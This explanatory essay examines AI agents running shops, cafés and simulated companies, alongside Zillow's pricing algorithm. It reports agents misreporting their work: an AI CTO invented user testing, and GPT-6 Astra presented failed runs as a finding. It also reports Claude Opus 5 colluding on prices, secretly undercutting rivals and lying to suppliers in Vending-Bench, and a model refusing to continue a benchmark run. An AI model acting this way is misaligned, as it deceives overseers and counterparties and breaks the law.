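In the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that it described as the shop's CEO. Anthropic hoped Cash would stop Claudius from giving money away. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and read the reports Claudius posted in a Slack channel. It announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%.

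Under Cash, the CEO agent, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused just over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit loses the shop the whole sale. These changes could have cancelled out. In an invented example, if 100 discounts of $5 fell to 20 while ten refunds of $20 rose to 30, the shop would have given away $700 both before and after. The business did begin to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this happened in spite of the CEO.

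Aghion and Tirole's warning about override counts applies here. Cash refused about one request in nine. That rate alone could mean either that Claudius mostly asked for reasonable things or that Cash approved requests with little scrutiny, but the rise in refunds suggests the second.

Cash was also unreliable on details. In one message, it congratulated Claudius on a good day and put the gap to the $15,000 revenue target at $12,287.25, but the figures in the same message give a gap of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions.

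Anthropic says Cash supervised poorly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so had many of the same blind spots. An engineer asked the shop for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

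The cost of shared blind spots is easy to work out. Suppose Claudius gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong and its boss fails to notice a fraction m of those. The share of all decisions that go wrong unnoticed is

p × m

If Claudius gets 20% of decisions wrong and its boss misses one mistake in five, 4% of decisions go wrong. A boss that reasons as Claudius does might miss four in five, and then 16% go wrong, so the shop pays for a second agent that removes only a fifth of the errors. For the same reason, the formal authority of the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model means little unless she investigates independently. A company could make the supervisor more independent by using another vendor's model, giving it information that its subordinate lacks, or keeping a person in the role. Anthropic inferred its explanation from one shop, though, and testing it would require a trial with a different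 model in Cash's place.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic credits the clear separation of roles. Adding an AI worker with its own job therefore helped this shop, though adding a layer of AI management probably did not.

### Andon Market

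For its next trial, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood. It gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate card and told it to open a store for under $100,000 and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna chose the concept, stock and prices, hired staff and commissioned a mural. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

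Many of these are core decisions, since they determined what the shop would compete on and who would work there. But people at Andon Labs had already made other core decisions. They chose the neighbourhood, the shop's budget and the length of the lease, and a retailer's rent and location strongly affect whether it can make money.

Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice. It asks "the Board", its human overseers, for help when a tool breaks or a strategic question is unclear. So it mostly decides on prices, stock and staff schedules alone, and it chooses when to ask for help.

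Luna made some mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. SFist reports that it forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. According to the magazine SUCCESS, it set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that it broke California labour law by letting an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May. Luna later said of the rota, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". These errors are worse than a bad tungsten price because they expose Andon Labs, the legal employer, to claims from its staff.

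The shop has not made a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted one within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), which cites TIME. That is about $7,800 a month, including setup costs. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost more than $6,600 a month, and the shop also has to pay for rent and stock. Either sales covered most of these costs or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account, in which case the shop's true loss is larger. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers.

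### The first dismissal

In July 2026 Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, although people did much of the deciding. The story spread widely after Perrigo (2026) reported it for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

The employee handbook Luna had written months earlier set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). An employee late for three shifts in four would reach the warning threshold after about four shifts. But the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna kept excusing the lateness, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. The employee had also gone out for snacks on the company card after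 Luna withdrew permission, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. When the staff member replied that the employee had already had warnings, Luna recommended dismissal. This account comes from Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and 凤凰网. Luna thought it best for a person to break the news in conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026). *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

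Accounts differ on who warned the employee. Stan writes that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. LobsterBlog, summarising Andon Labs' data, writes that Luna and the agent in the Stockholm café forgave all 27 late arrivals at the two businesses without a warning. 凤凰网 reports that Andon Labs staff had spoken to the employee formally and in person several times. If so, Luna changed its mind based on facts it had no record of.

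In Fama and Jensen's terms, Andon Labs raised the question, ratified the answer and implemented it. Luna only recommended an answer, and changed it when a person gave it a reason to. Luna needed too much prompting to be credited with the decision. It had little formal authority to dismiss staff, and in this case its real authority was not much greater.

Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones reached the same decision and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays began with the reminder about the handbook, they tested whether a model would dismiss someone once it had the facts, but Luna's difficulty had been noticing them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted much earlier.

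Luna was lenient in other ways. According to LobsterBlog, Luna and the café's agent paid above the market rate and approved every request for time off, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the shop closed. One of Luna's remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset about the dismissal and worried more that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. Supervising and motivating people is one of the four jobs of a hierarchy, and Luna did very little of it.

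Petersson expects the opposite problem later. He told Inc., in the article The Star republished, that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want such models as bosses. Models already differ in how often they favor employees. LobsterBlog reports that in Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between an employee and the business, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. As with Block's backlog, a change of model could bring a stricter personnel policy that nobody had chosen.

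### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Gemini. Mona found the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits, according to Business Today (2026). Two baristas make and serve everything, and Mona sends them instructions on Slack.

Mona handled the setup well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that, after receiving the lease, Mona listed its tasks in order of priority, including registering the business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days it had advertised jobs, rejected candidates without enough coffee experience and arranged interviews. Landymore's (2026) *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* reports that Mona also arranged electricity and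 internet, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona was much worse at running the café from day to day. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread and on others none in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

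Hanna Petersson, who works on the experiment at Andon Labs, blames Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account. Claudius went back to discounts within days and Luna lost track of its handbook, so all three agents had trouble acting on what they had already learned. Block's company world model would give agents a fuller record, but they would still have to consult it. Luna could retrieve its handbook as soon as someone told it to search, but for weeks nothing prompted it to.

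The baristas also ended up doing part of the manager's job, because Mona passed unusual cases down to them instead of the reverse. They were at the bottom of the hierarchy, but they were the ones who knew about eggs. Mona often messaged them outside working hours, which PC Gamer notes annoys people in Sweden more than in most places. Still, the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026).

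In its first few weeks the café sold about $5,700 worth of coffee and food, and less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. These figures are not enough to support the claim in Landymore's article that the AI is "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* points out that much of the money went on one-off costs, and if the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for most of the $16,000 spent.

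The early sales also looked better than they were. The café took in about $4,000 in its first fourteen days, but about 30% of that came from two deals. One man paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away through codes that people could redeem later, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café still had to make whatever coffees people claimed, and it could not count on more such deals once the novelty wore off.

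Sales had fallen sharply by the autumn. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day in spring. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. If a customer spends $6, ten sales bring in $60, so Mona may cost about $60 on such a day. A human manager would cost several times as much. The AI's fees are high only relative to the café's very low sales, and a better manager might have kept more of its spring customers.

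### Reports of work that nobody did

Besides forgetting what they have done, agents can make false claims. The clearest example comes from HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in 2025 and staffed almost entirely with AI agents. Ratliff wrote in Wired that the agent serving as chief technology officer phoned him to say that user testing had finished the previous Friday and mobile performance was up by 40%. There had been no user testing, and the company had no development team. The agents' software added summaries of what they said to their memories, so they could later repeat an invented result as fact. Luna made a smaller false claim when it explained to NBC why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea. The personal finance site Moneywise reports that Luna emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sells no tea.

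This matters for an AI that briefs management, because a chief executive who has removed the managers between herself and the work depends on the system's account of it and has no managers to tell her that the testing never happened. If the system bases its account on agents' own reports, one invented claim can appear in the summary, the forecast and the budget, and each will seem to confirm the others. Companies can guard against this by collecting evidence that the agent doesn't write itself, such as test logs, customers' payments or a record of the software it changed. Block's practice of logging each agent's actions helps, provided that a person or another system compares the log with the agent's report.

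### What trials this small can show

There is only one boutique and one café, and neither can be compared with a human-run shop that has the same budget and is on the same street. New human-run shops also often lose money in their first months. The $39,000 loss in Cow Hollow is therefore weak evidence about whether Luna chooses stock worse than a person would, and SFist reports that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative.

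Publicity biases the results in both directions. Curious visitors in Stockholm bought coffee they would not have bought from an ordinary café, while Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius, which few ordinary customers would do. Barmann calls Andon Market a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up that owns it, though he also thinks it could be a sign of what ordinary businesses will do. Andon Labs gains attention from failures as well as successes, and the funniest stories spread most widely, so the coverage probably gives too much weight to the order for 3,000 rubber gloves compared with the orders Mona got right.

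How much human help Luna gets is the hardest thing to judge. A log of the decisions people prompted, corrected or blocked would settle much of the argument over how far Luna runs the shop. Someone on the forum Hacker News asked Andon Market for one, and the reply gave Luna's own estimate and some examples. This is weak evidence, because Luna has misdescribed its own stock. Andon Labs' staff also have reasons to help, since they are responsible for the employees and the lease. Andon Market therefore still has management, with an AI manager and a team of lab staff overseeing about three shop workers. That is more supervision per worker than an ordinary boutique has.

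The trials are better evidence about particular weaknesses, because one clear case proves that a weakness exists. An agent can write a policy and fail to apply it for months, a supervisor running on the same model can approve an illegal contract, and a capable organiser can be poor at reordering bread. These findings apply to the models in use at the time. Project Vend ran on models from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much stronger ones. The model at Andon Market may also have changed, since The Star gives it as Claude Opus 4.8 by August, although Stan still gives Sonnet 4.6. Project Vend's results improved greatly within months, between phase one and phase two, so the shops' losses are a poor guide to what a current model would earn. It is less clear that a stronger model would check its own handbook without being prompted.

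## CEO-Bench: a simulated start-up run for 500 days

A simulation lets researchers test different managers under the same starting conditions, which they couldn't do with the boutique in Cow Hollow. *CEO-Bench*, by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) at Princeton, puts different AI models in charge of the same fictional start-up, which sells subscriptions to AI software. Each model starts with $1 million in cash and runs the company for 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash it has at the end, and a run stops early if the company goes bankrupt.

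These models control more than Block intends its AI system to. They decide how to divide money among advertising, development and customer support, which of 26 customer groups to pursue, what to charge and which research projects to start. But the simulation leaves out much of a chief executive's job, including compliance, security and fundraising. The company has no staff to hire or motivate. Its product is a quality score, so the agent chooses how much to spend on raising it, and for which customers, but never has to think of a new feature. CEO-Bench therefore tests how well an AI system allocates money and picks markets, but provides no evidence about how many managers a company needs.

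### Hidden customers and copying rivals

The agent acts through 34 tools, which it calls from Python programs it writes. It can search 19 database tables covering orders, subscriptions, support tickets, cash and similar records. It can't see what customers want, how satisfied they are, when competitors will launch something or how the economy is doing. Some customer groups stay unknown until the agent pays for market research, and the findings take time to arrive.

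Each customer compares the product with a personal standard that rises with the price:

surplus = perceived quality − quality required at that price

Customers choose the plan with the largest surplus, and cancel on a billing day if no plan meets their standard. Suppose, with invented scores, that a customer paying $25 a month requires a quality of 50 and perceives 55, so she renews. Then a competitor launches a better product, which raises her requirement to 58. Unless the agent improves the product or cuts the price before her next bill, she cancels, and the agent finds out only then.

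Competitors also copy the agent's improvements, though some of their launches are random. When the agent has improved the product for everyone, a competitor's launch can raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of that improvement. If the agent has added 10 points of quality, for example, customers may soon expect 2 to 5 points more. Improvements for a single customer group are harder to copy.

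The costs of growth come well before the income. The company pays for advertising and development immediately, but customers pay every 30 days and research projects finish after a random delay. Economic figures come out late. The agent can read a public feed of customers' posts, but upset customers and large accounts post more often than others, so the feed is a skewed sample.

### A week in charge

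At the start of each simulated week, the software around the model deletes the model's record of what it has done. The agent keeps only its instructions and a memory file that it writes itself. Luna wrote a staff handbook and then lost track of it, which can't happen with the memory file because the agent always has it in view. But if the agent doesn't write a lesson down, it has to relearn it from the database.

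In a typical week, the agent might search the subscriptions table for customers with bills due and find that one group is cancelling faster than the rest. It could then cut that group's price, move advertising money from one channel to another, buy more server capacity and make a new offer to a business customer who turned down the last one. It can take any number of steps, and it also submits a forecast of the company's cash four weeks ahead. It then calls a tool that moves the simulation forward seven days, during which new customers sign up, servers may fail, and customers with bills due renew, switch plans or cancel.

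On day 469 of its best run, for example, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to estimate how much the company would gain or lose the following week. The company had 7,061 customers, and 2,067 of them were due to pay a total of $348,593 that week. Fable 5 calculated that the company would gain $8,500 if 85% of them renewed and lose $52,700 if only 65% did, which implies a break-even renewal rate of about 82%. The program also included a fallback for a very bad week, in which the company would switch to a cheaper AI model and cut support spending to the minimum.

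### Most of the companies lost money

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. Of the 48 companies, 25 went bankrupt. Only three models finished above $1 million even in their best run, and a fixed rule that used no language model beat all of them.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | None reported | 500 |
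| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

These are revised figures. In the first version, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the three models that finished above the starting balance, and The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the rule beat nearly all the models. According to Chen and colleagues, one of Fable 5's June runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two some requests went to Opus 4.8 after refusals.

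The published results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since released. Newer models would probably do better, since the strongest models in the table are also among the most recent.

Caution did not protect the companies from losses. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost almost two-thirds of its money even in its best run. Claude Opus 4.7 kept cutting its spending and waited, and its best company ended with about $71,000. Fable 5's best company spent money on winning customers and on development, and its balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An owner who judged Fable 5 by its bank balance in the first month would have had reason to dismiss it.

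Running the simulated company for 500 days cost only $265 in model fees in Fable 5's best run and $153 in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What the stronger models did differently

Advertising channels differ in how well they reach each customer group, and the agent has to learn the differences from past sales. An agent that guessed would put 20% of its advertising money into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in more than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in less. The two stronger models also made much smaller errors forecasting their cash in the first four weeks.

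The clearest difference is in development spending. Fable 5 put 88% of it into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. This fits the simulator, where competitors copy general improvements more easily. It may not carry over to real markets, where a general improvement can be just as hard to copy.

The researchers also counted how often each model used the word "if" in its notes, as a measure of planning. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used it more than the other three models. This is weak evidence of planning, because a model can write "if" without acting on it, but the quoted notes do contain real contingency plans. All of these comparisons are between the same two strong models and three that did worse, so they can't separate the effect of one habit from the effect of being a better model.

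The three most successful companies were run in very different ways. Fable 5 kept a modest customer base into the final week. Its 7,061 customers were paying about $1.2 million a month near the end, although costs used up nearly all of it. Opus 4.8 won many customers early, then let the number fall to zero partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and wound its customer base down to nothing by day 420. Because the score is cash on day 500, a company with no customers scores the same as one with thousands if both hold the same cash. A real owner would also care whether the company was still operating. Botha left open what Block's system should optimise, and CEO-Bench shows that the choice matters, because maximising cash by a fixed date can mean closing the business.

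### The 50-day run and the software around the model

The researchers also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximise cash over that period. None of the models finished above $1 million. The researchers conclude that today's models are weak even at short-term goals. Another explanation is that 50 days leaves time for only one or two payments from each customer, so a profit may have been impossible. In that case, the best strategy would have been to spend as little as possible. The result would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also run the rule for 50 days.

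The software around the model made a large difference to its results. Most runs used a minimal program that gives the model a command line, a way to read and edit files, and the memory file. When the researchers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering. A company that installs an AI system to make core decisions is therefore choosing both a model and its software, and a test of the model in one program is a poor guide to its performance in another.

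### How much the rule's victory proves

A simple rule beat every AI model on CEO-Bench. The rule sets prices once, sells to a single customer group, spends $6,000 a day on development for that group and $750 a day on advertising, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. It does no market research, never negotiates with business customers and ignores social media.

But the rule had two advantages. The researchers wrote a template for it, tried 24 combinations of prices, customer groups, spending levels and cash reserves in the same simulated market, and reported the best one, while each AI model had three attempts and couldn't learn from one to the next. The rule also read from the simulator's own table which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the models had to spend their company's money to find out.

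CEO-Bench used only one random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random events, so the rule may suit that market and do poorly in others. A fairer test would choose the rule in one simulated market and then run it in another. The result shows that a steady, narrow plan was available and made more money than any model's plan, but it doesn't show that a company would do better with a fixed rule than with Fable 5 in an unfamiliar market.

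Reporting only each model's best run overstates how well the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol's two other companies went bankrupt around day 190, so its average over three runs is about $3.8 million, a third of the headline figure. Fable 5's average is at most $8.4 million, since one of its companies also failed. The risk of bankruptcy matters because the owner of a real company gets only one run. Three runs are too few to estimate that risk precisely, but it was clearly high for the second-best model.

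No human played CEO-Bench, so we don't know how a human chief executive would have done. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a similar test, AI models manage a football club for 20 simulated years, with hidden player abilities, rival clubs that adapt and a board that can fire the manager. Six people who had never played it took the same test. Four failed before the end, and the best of the six finished at the bottom of the models' ranking. Experienced players might have beaten the models, but these results hint that a simulated company that bankrupts most AI models might bankrupt most people too.

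The researchers also estimate that a near-perfect player could finish with about $2.2 billion, which would put Fable 5's result at about 0.6% of that amount. The estimate is much less informative than it looks because the plan behind it starts all ten levels of research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, although the company has only $1 million. The researchers describe the estimate as a rough measure of the room for improvement, not as a strategy they have shown to work.

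### Vending machines that compete

Andon Labs, which ran the snack shop in Project Vend, also has a simulated version. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. On the public leaderboard, which averages five runs, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000. Profits in this test grow fairly steadily once an agent finds reliable suppliers, whereas an agent in CEO-Bench has to spend heavily for months before it knows whether the spending worked.

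In the competitive version, several models run machines on the same busy San Francisco street and can email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

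Price-fixing agreements are illegal in most countries whether or not the parties keep them. The models were told only that they were being scored on money, and some may have treated the street as a simulation, so their behavior in a real shop is hard to predict. But a company that chose its AI system by comparing simulated profits would have picked the one that lied most. Seymour Cash nearly signed an illegal onion contract because it lacked information about the law. An agent that breaks agreements because doing so is profitable is a more serious problem, since better information wouldn't help.

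### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has instead given AI models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders checked each piece of work against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

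The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' pieces if a person had submitted them. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse on work that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

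One of their mistakes, like the invented user testing at HurumoAI, would have misled anyone who read only the report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

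Even a much higher score would be further from full automation than it might seem. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the model would meet all ten in only 35% of reports. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher, but a person would still have to read every report to find the good ones. Block expects player-coaches and individual contributors to do this checking with far fewer managers around them.

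Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and none of them is a core decision about money or markets. But the test does give evidence of progress. Hong and her colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that the founders of Skyfall AI, a start-up based in Toronto and San Francisco, plan to buy an existing company for up to $1 million and install an AI chief executive. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* says the target is a small online retailer or a subscription software business. The founders, Sam Pasupalak, Sumit Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, say they first tested their AI on the theme park computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon.

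NextView's *Beyond the next word*, which explains why the venture capital firm invested, says that people will still sign the legal paperwork and set up the initial systems. Skyfall announced the plan in the summer of 2026 and doesn't appear to have announced a purchase since, so there are no results to judge yet.

PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* points out that small businesses are expensive to own because each one needs a manager. Suppose a $1 million business earns $250,000 a year before it pays its manager $120,000. If software could do the manager's job for a few thousand dollars, the owner's profit would almost double, and an investor could buy dozens of such businesses without hiring a manager for each.

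PYMNTS considers what would follow if the AI doubled the company's revenue in six months, but revenue growth alone would be a poor measure of success. If a company with $20,000 a month in sales spent an extra $30,000 a month on advertising to bring in another $20,000, it would double its revenue and be $10,000 a month worse off. Six months is also a short trial. GPT-5.6 Sol's two failed companies in CEO-Bench were both still operating after six months, then went bankrupt within about two weeks.

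UNLEASH (2026), a human resources publication, objects that a business this small has hardly any organisation. It has no middle managers who garble the decisions they pass down, and no team that quietly stopped following a policy because nobody explained it. Skyfall's AI could double such a company's profits without showing whether it could replace the managers of a larger one. The experiment would still help investors who buy small companies, because they mostly need to know whether the AI can set prices, keep customers and avoid running out of money.

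## Zillow's house-buying algorithm, and trials of managers who overrule software

Zillow, an American property website, let software guide how it spent billions of dollars, far more than any of Andon Labs' agents controlled. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses from their owners, did light repairs and resold them. On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) said it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but employees who spoke to reporters mostly blamed managers who had overruled the software.

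### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow already published Zestimates, automatic estimates of the current values of more than 100 million American homes. An owner who liked her Zestimate could ask Zillow for an offer. Shareholders who sued the company describe the next steps in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Pricing analysts adjusted the figure, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as its initial cash offer in some markets.

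Each offer was routine, but together the offers determined where the company's money went. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) show that its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later.

Zillow meant to earn fees for a quick sale, not to profit from rising prices. In the shareholder letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, it said it aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It wanted its average result per house to stay within 2% of breaking even. On a $400,000 house that is $8,000 either way, so a forecast 5% ($20,000) too high puts the result far outside the range. Zillow also had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, because it needed time to repair and sell the house.

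It missed the range in both directions. Zillow's (2021) executives reported on the earnings call that the average result had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It wrote down its inventory by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had already agreed to buy. It had 9,800 houses in stock and 8,200 under contract, according to Fortune (2021). The losses came to about $30,000 a house, according to Kiger's *Flip Flop* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a workforce of roughly 8,000, so the cut eliminated about 2,000 jobs.

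The estimate of the damage was also inaccurate. Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had projected.

### Why the business lost money

House prices kept rising in the autumn of 2021, but much more slowly, and a forecast that carries recent growth forward is too high when growth slows. Suppose prices have been rising 2% a month, so the software expects a $400,000 house to gain 6% in three months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house gains 1.5% and the forecast is $18,000 too high. Zillow's errors fit this pattern. In the first half of the year, its models lagged behind a fast-rising market, so it bid too little and made more per house than it intended. In the second half, it bid too much. It is therefore hard to treat the forecast error and the slowing market as separate causes.

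Owners also chose which offers to accept. Suppose ten identical houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $380,000 for five and $420,000 for the other five. Its average error is zero, but if only the owners with the higher offers sell, it overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor who co-wrote a 2020 paper on the risks of this business, told Kiger that owners of flawed houses are the most eager to accept an average price. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* makes the same argument. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it.

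In early 2021 Zillow's executives defended the accuracy of their offers by pointing out that owners who turned Zillow down later sold for almost exactly what it had offered. But that comparison leaves out the houses Zillow bought, where adverse selection would show up. Still, adverse selection can't explain the timing of Zillow's losses, because owners could refuse low offers in the spring just as easily as in the autumn, and in the spring Zillow made almost 6% a house. Adverse selection probably reduced Zillow's profit on every batch without causing the swing from gain to loss.

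The other cause was a human decision to buy faster. Zillow bought only 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, missed its target and was falling behind its rival Opendoor. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which automatically raised offers by as much as 7% above the algorithm's price, according to the shareholders' allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. It also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom stopped taking its work, so unrepaired houses piled up while the market slowed.

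The shareholders' allegations haven't gone to trial. Zillow argued that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" from the first day, according to Law360. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). But some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lawsuit. Zillow's executives said on the earnings call that they had decided to grow after a strong first quarter, and Seru also says that Zillow bid more than its model predicted.

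At a loss of roughly $30,000 a house, buying 9,680 houses loses about $290 million, close to the quarter's write-down. Buying 1,856, as in the first quarter, would have lost about $56 million. Bad forecasts made the typical house a loss, and the decision to buy faster made the total loss about five times as large. The price increases probably added to the loss per house too. An extra 7% on a house that the software had priced correctly at $400,000 costs $28,000, almost as much as the average loss. But 7% was the maximum, and in the spring part of the increase corrected for a model that was bidding too low.

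Zillow Offers is therefore a poor example of an algorithm failing at a core decision. Software helped price each house, but managers decided how many to buy and how far above the software's price to bid.

### When a manager disagrees with the software

Zillow's Project Ketchup raised offers across the board, whereas managers in many companies overrule software one case at a time. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, for example, algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

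Letting a manager overrule the software makes a difference only when the two disagree. If a good override gains as much as a bad one loses, she has to be right in more than half of those cases for it to help. She can be a worse judge than the software overall and still be useful, as long as she steps in only where it is missing something.

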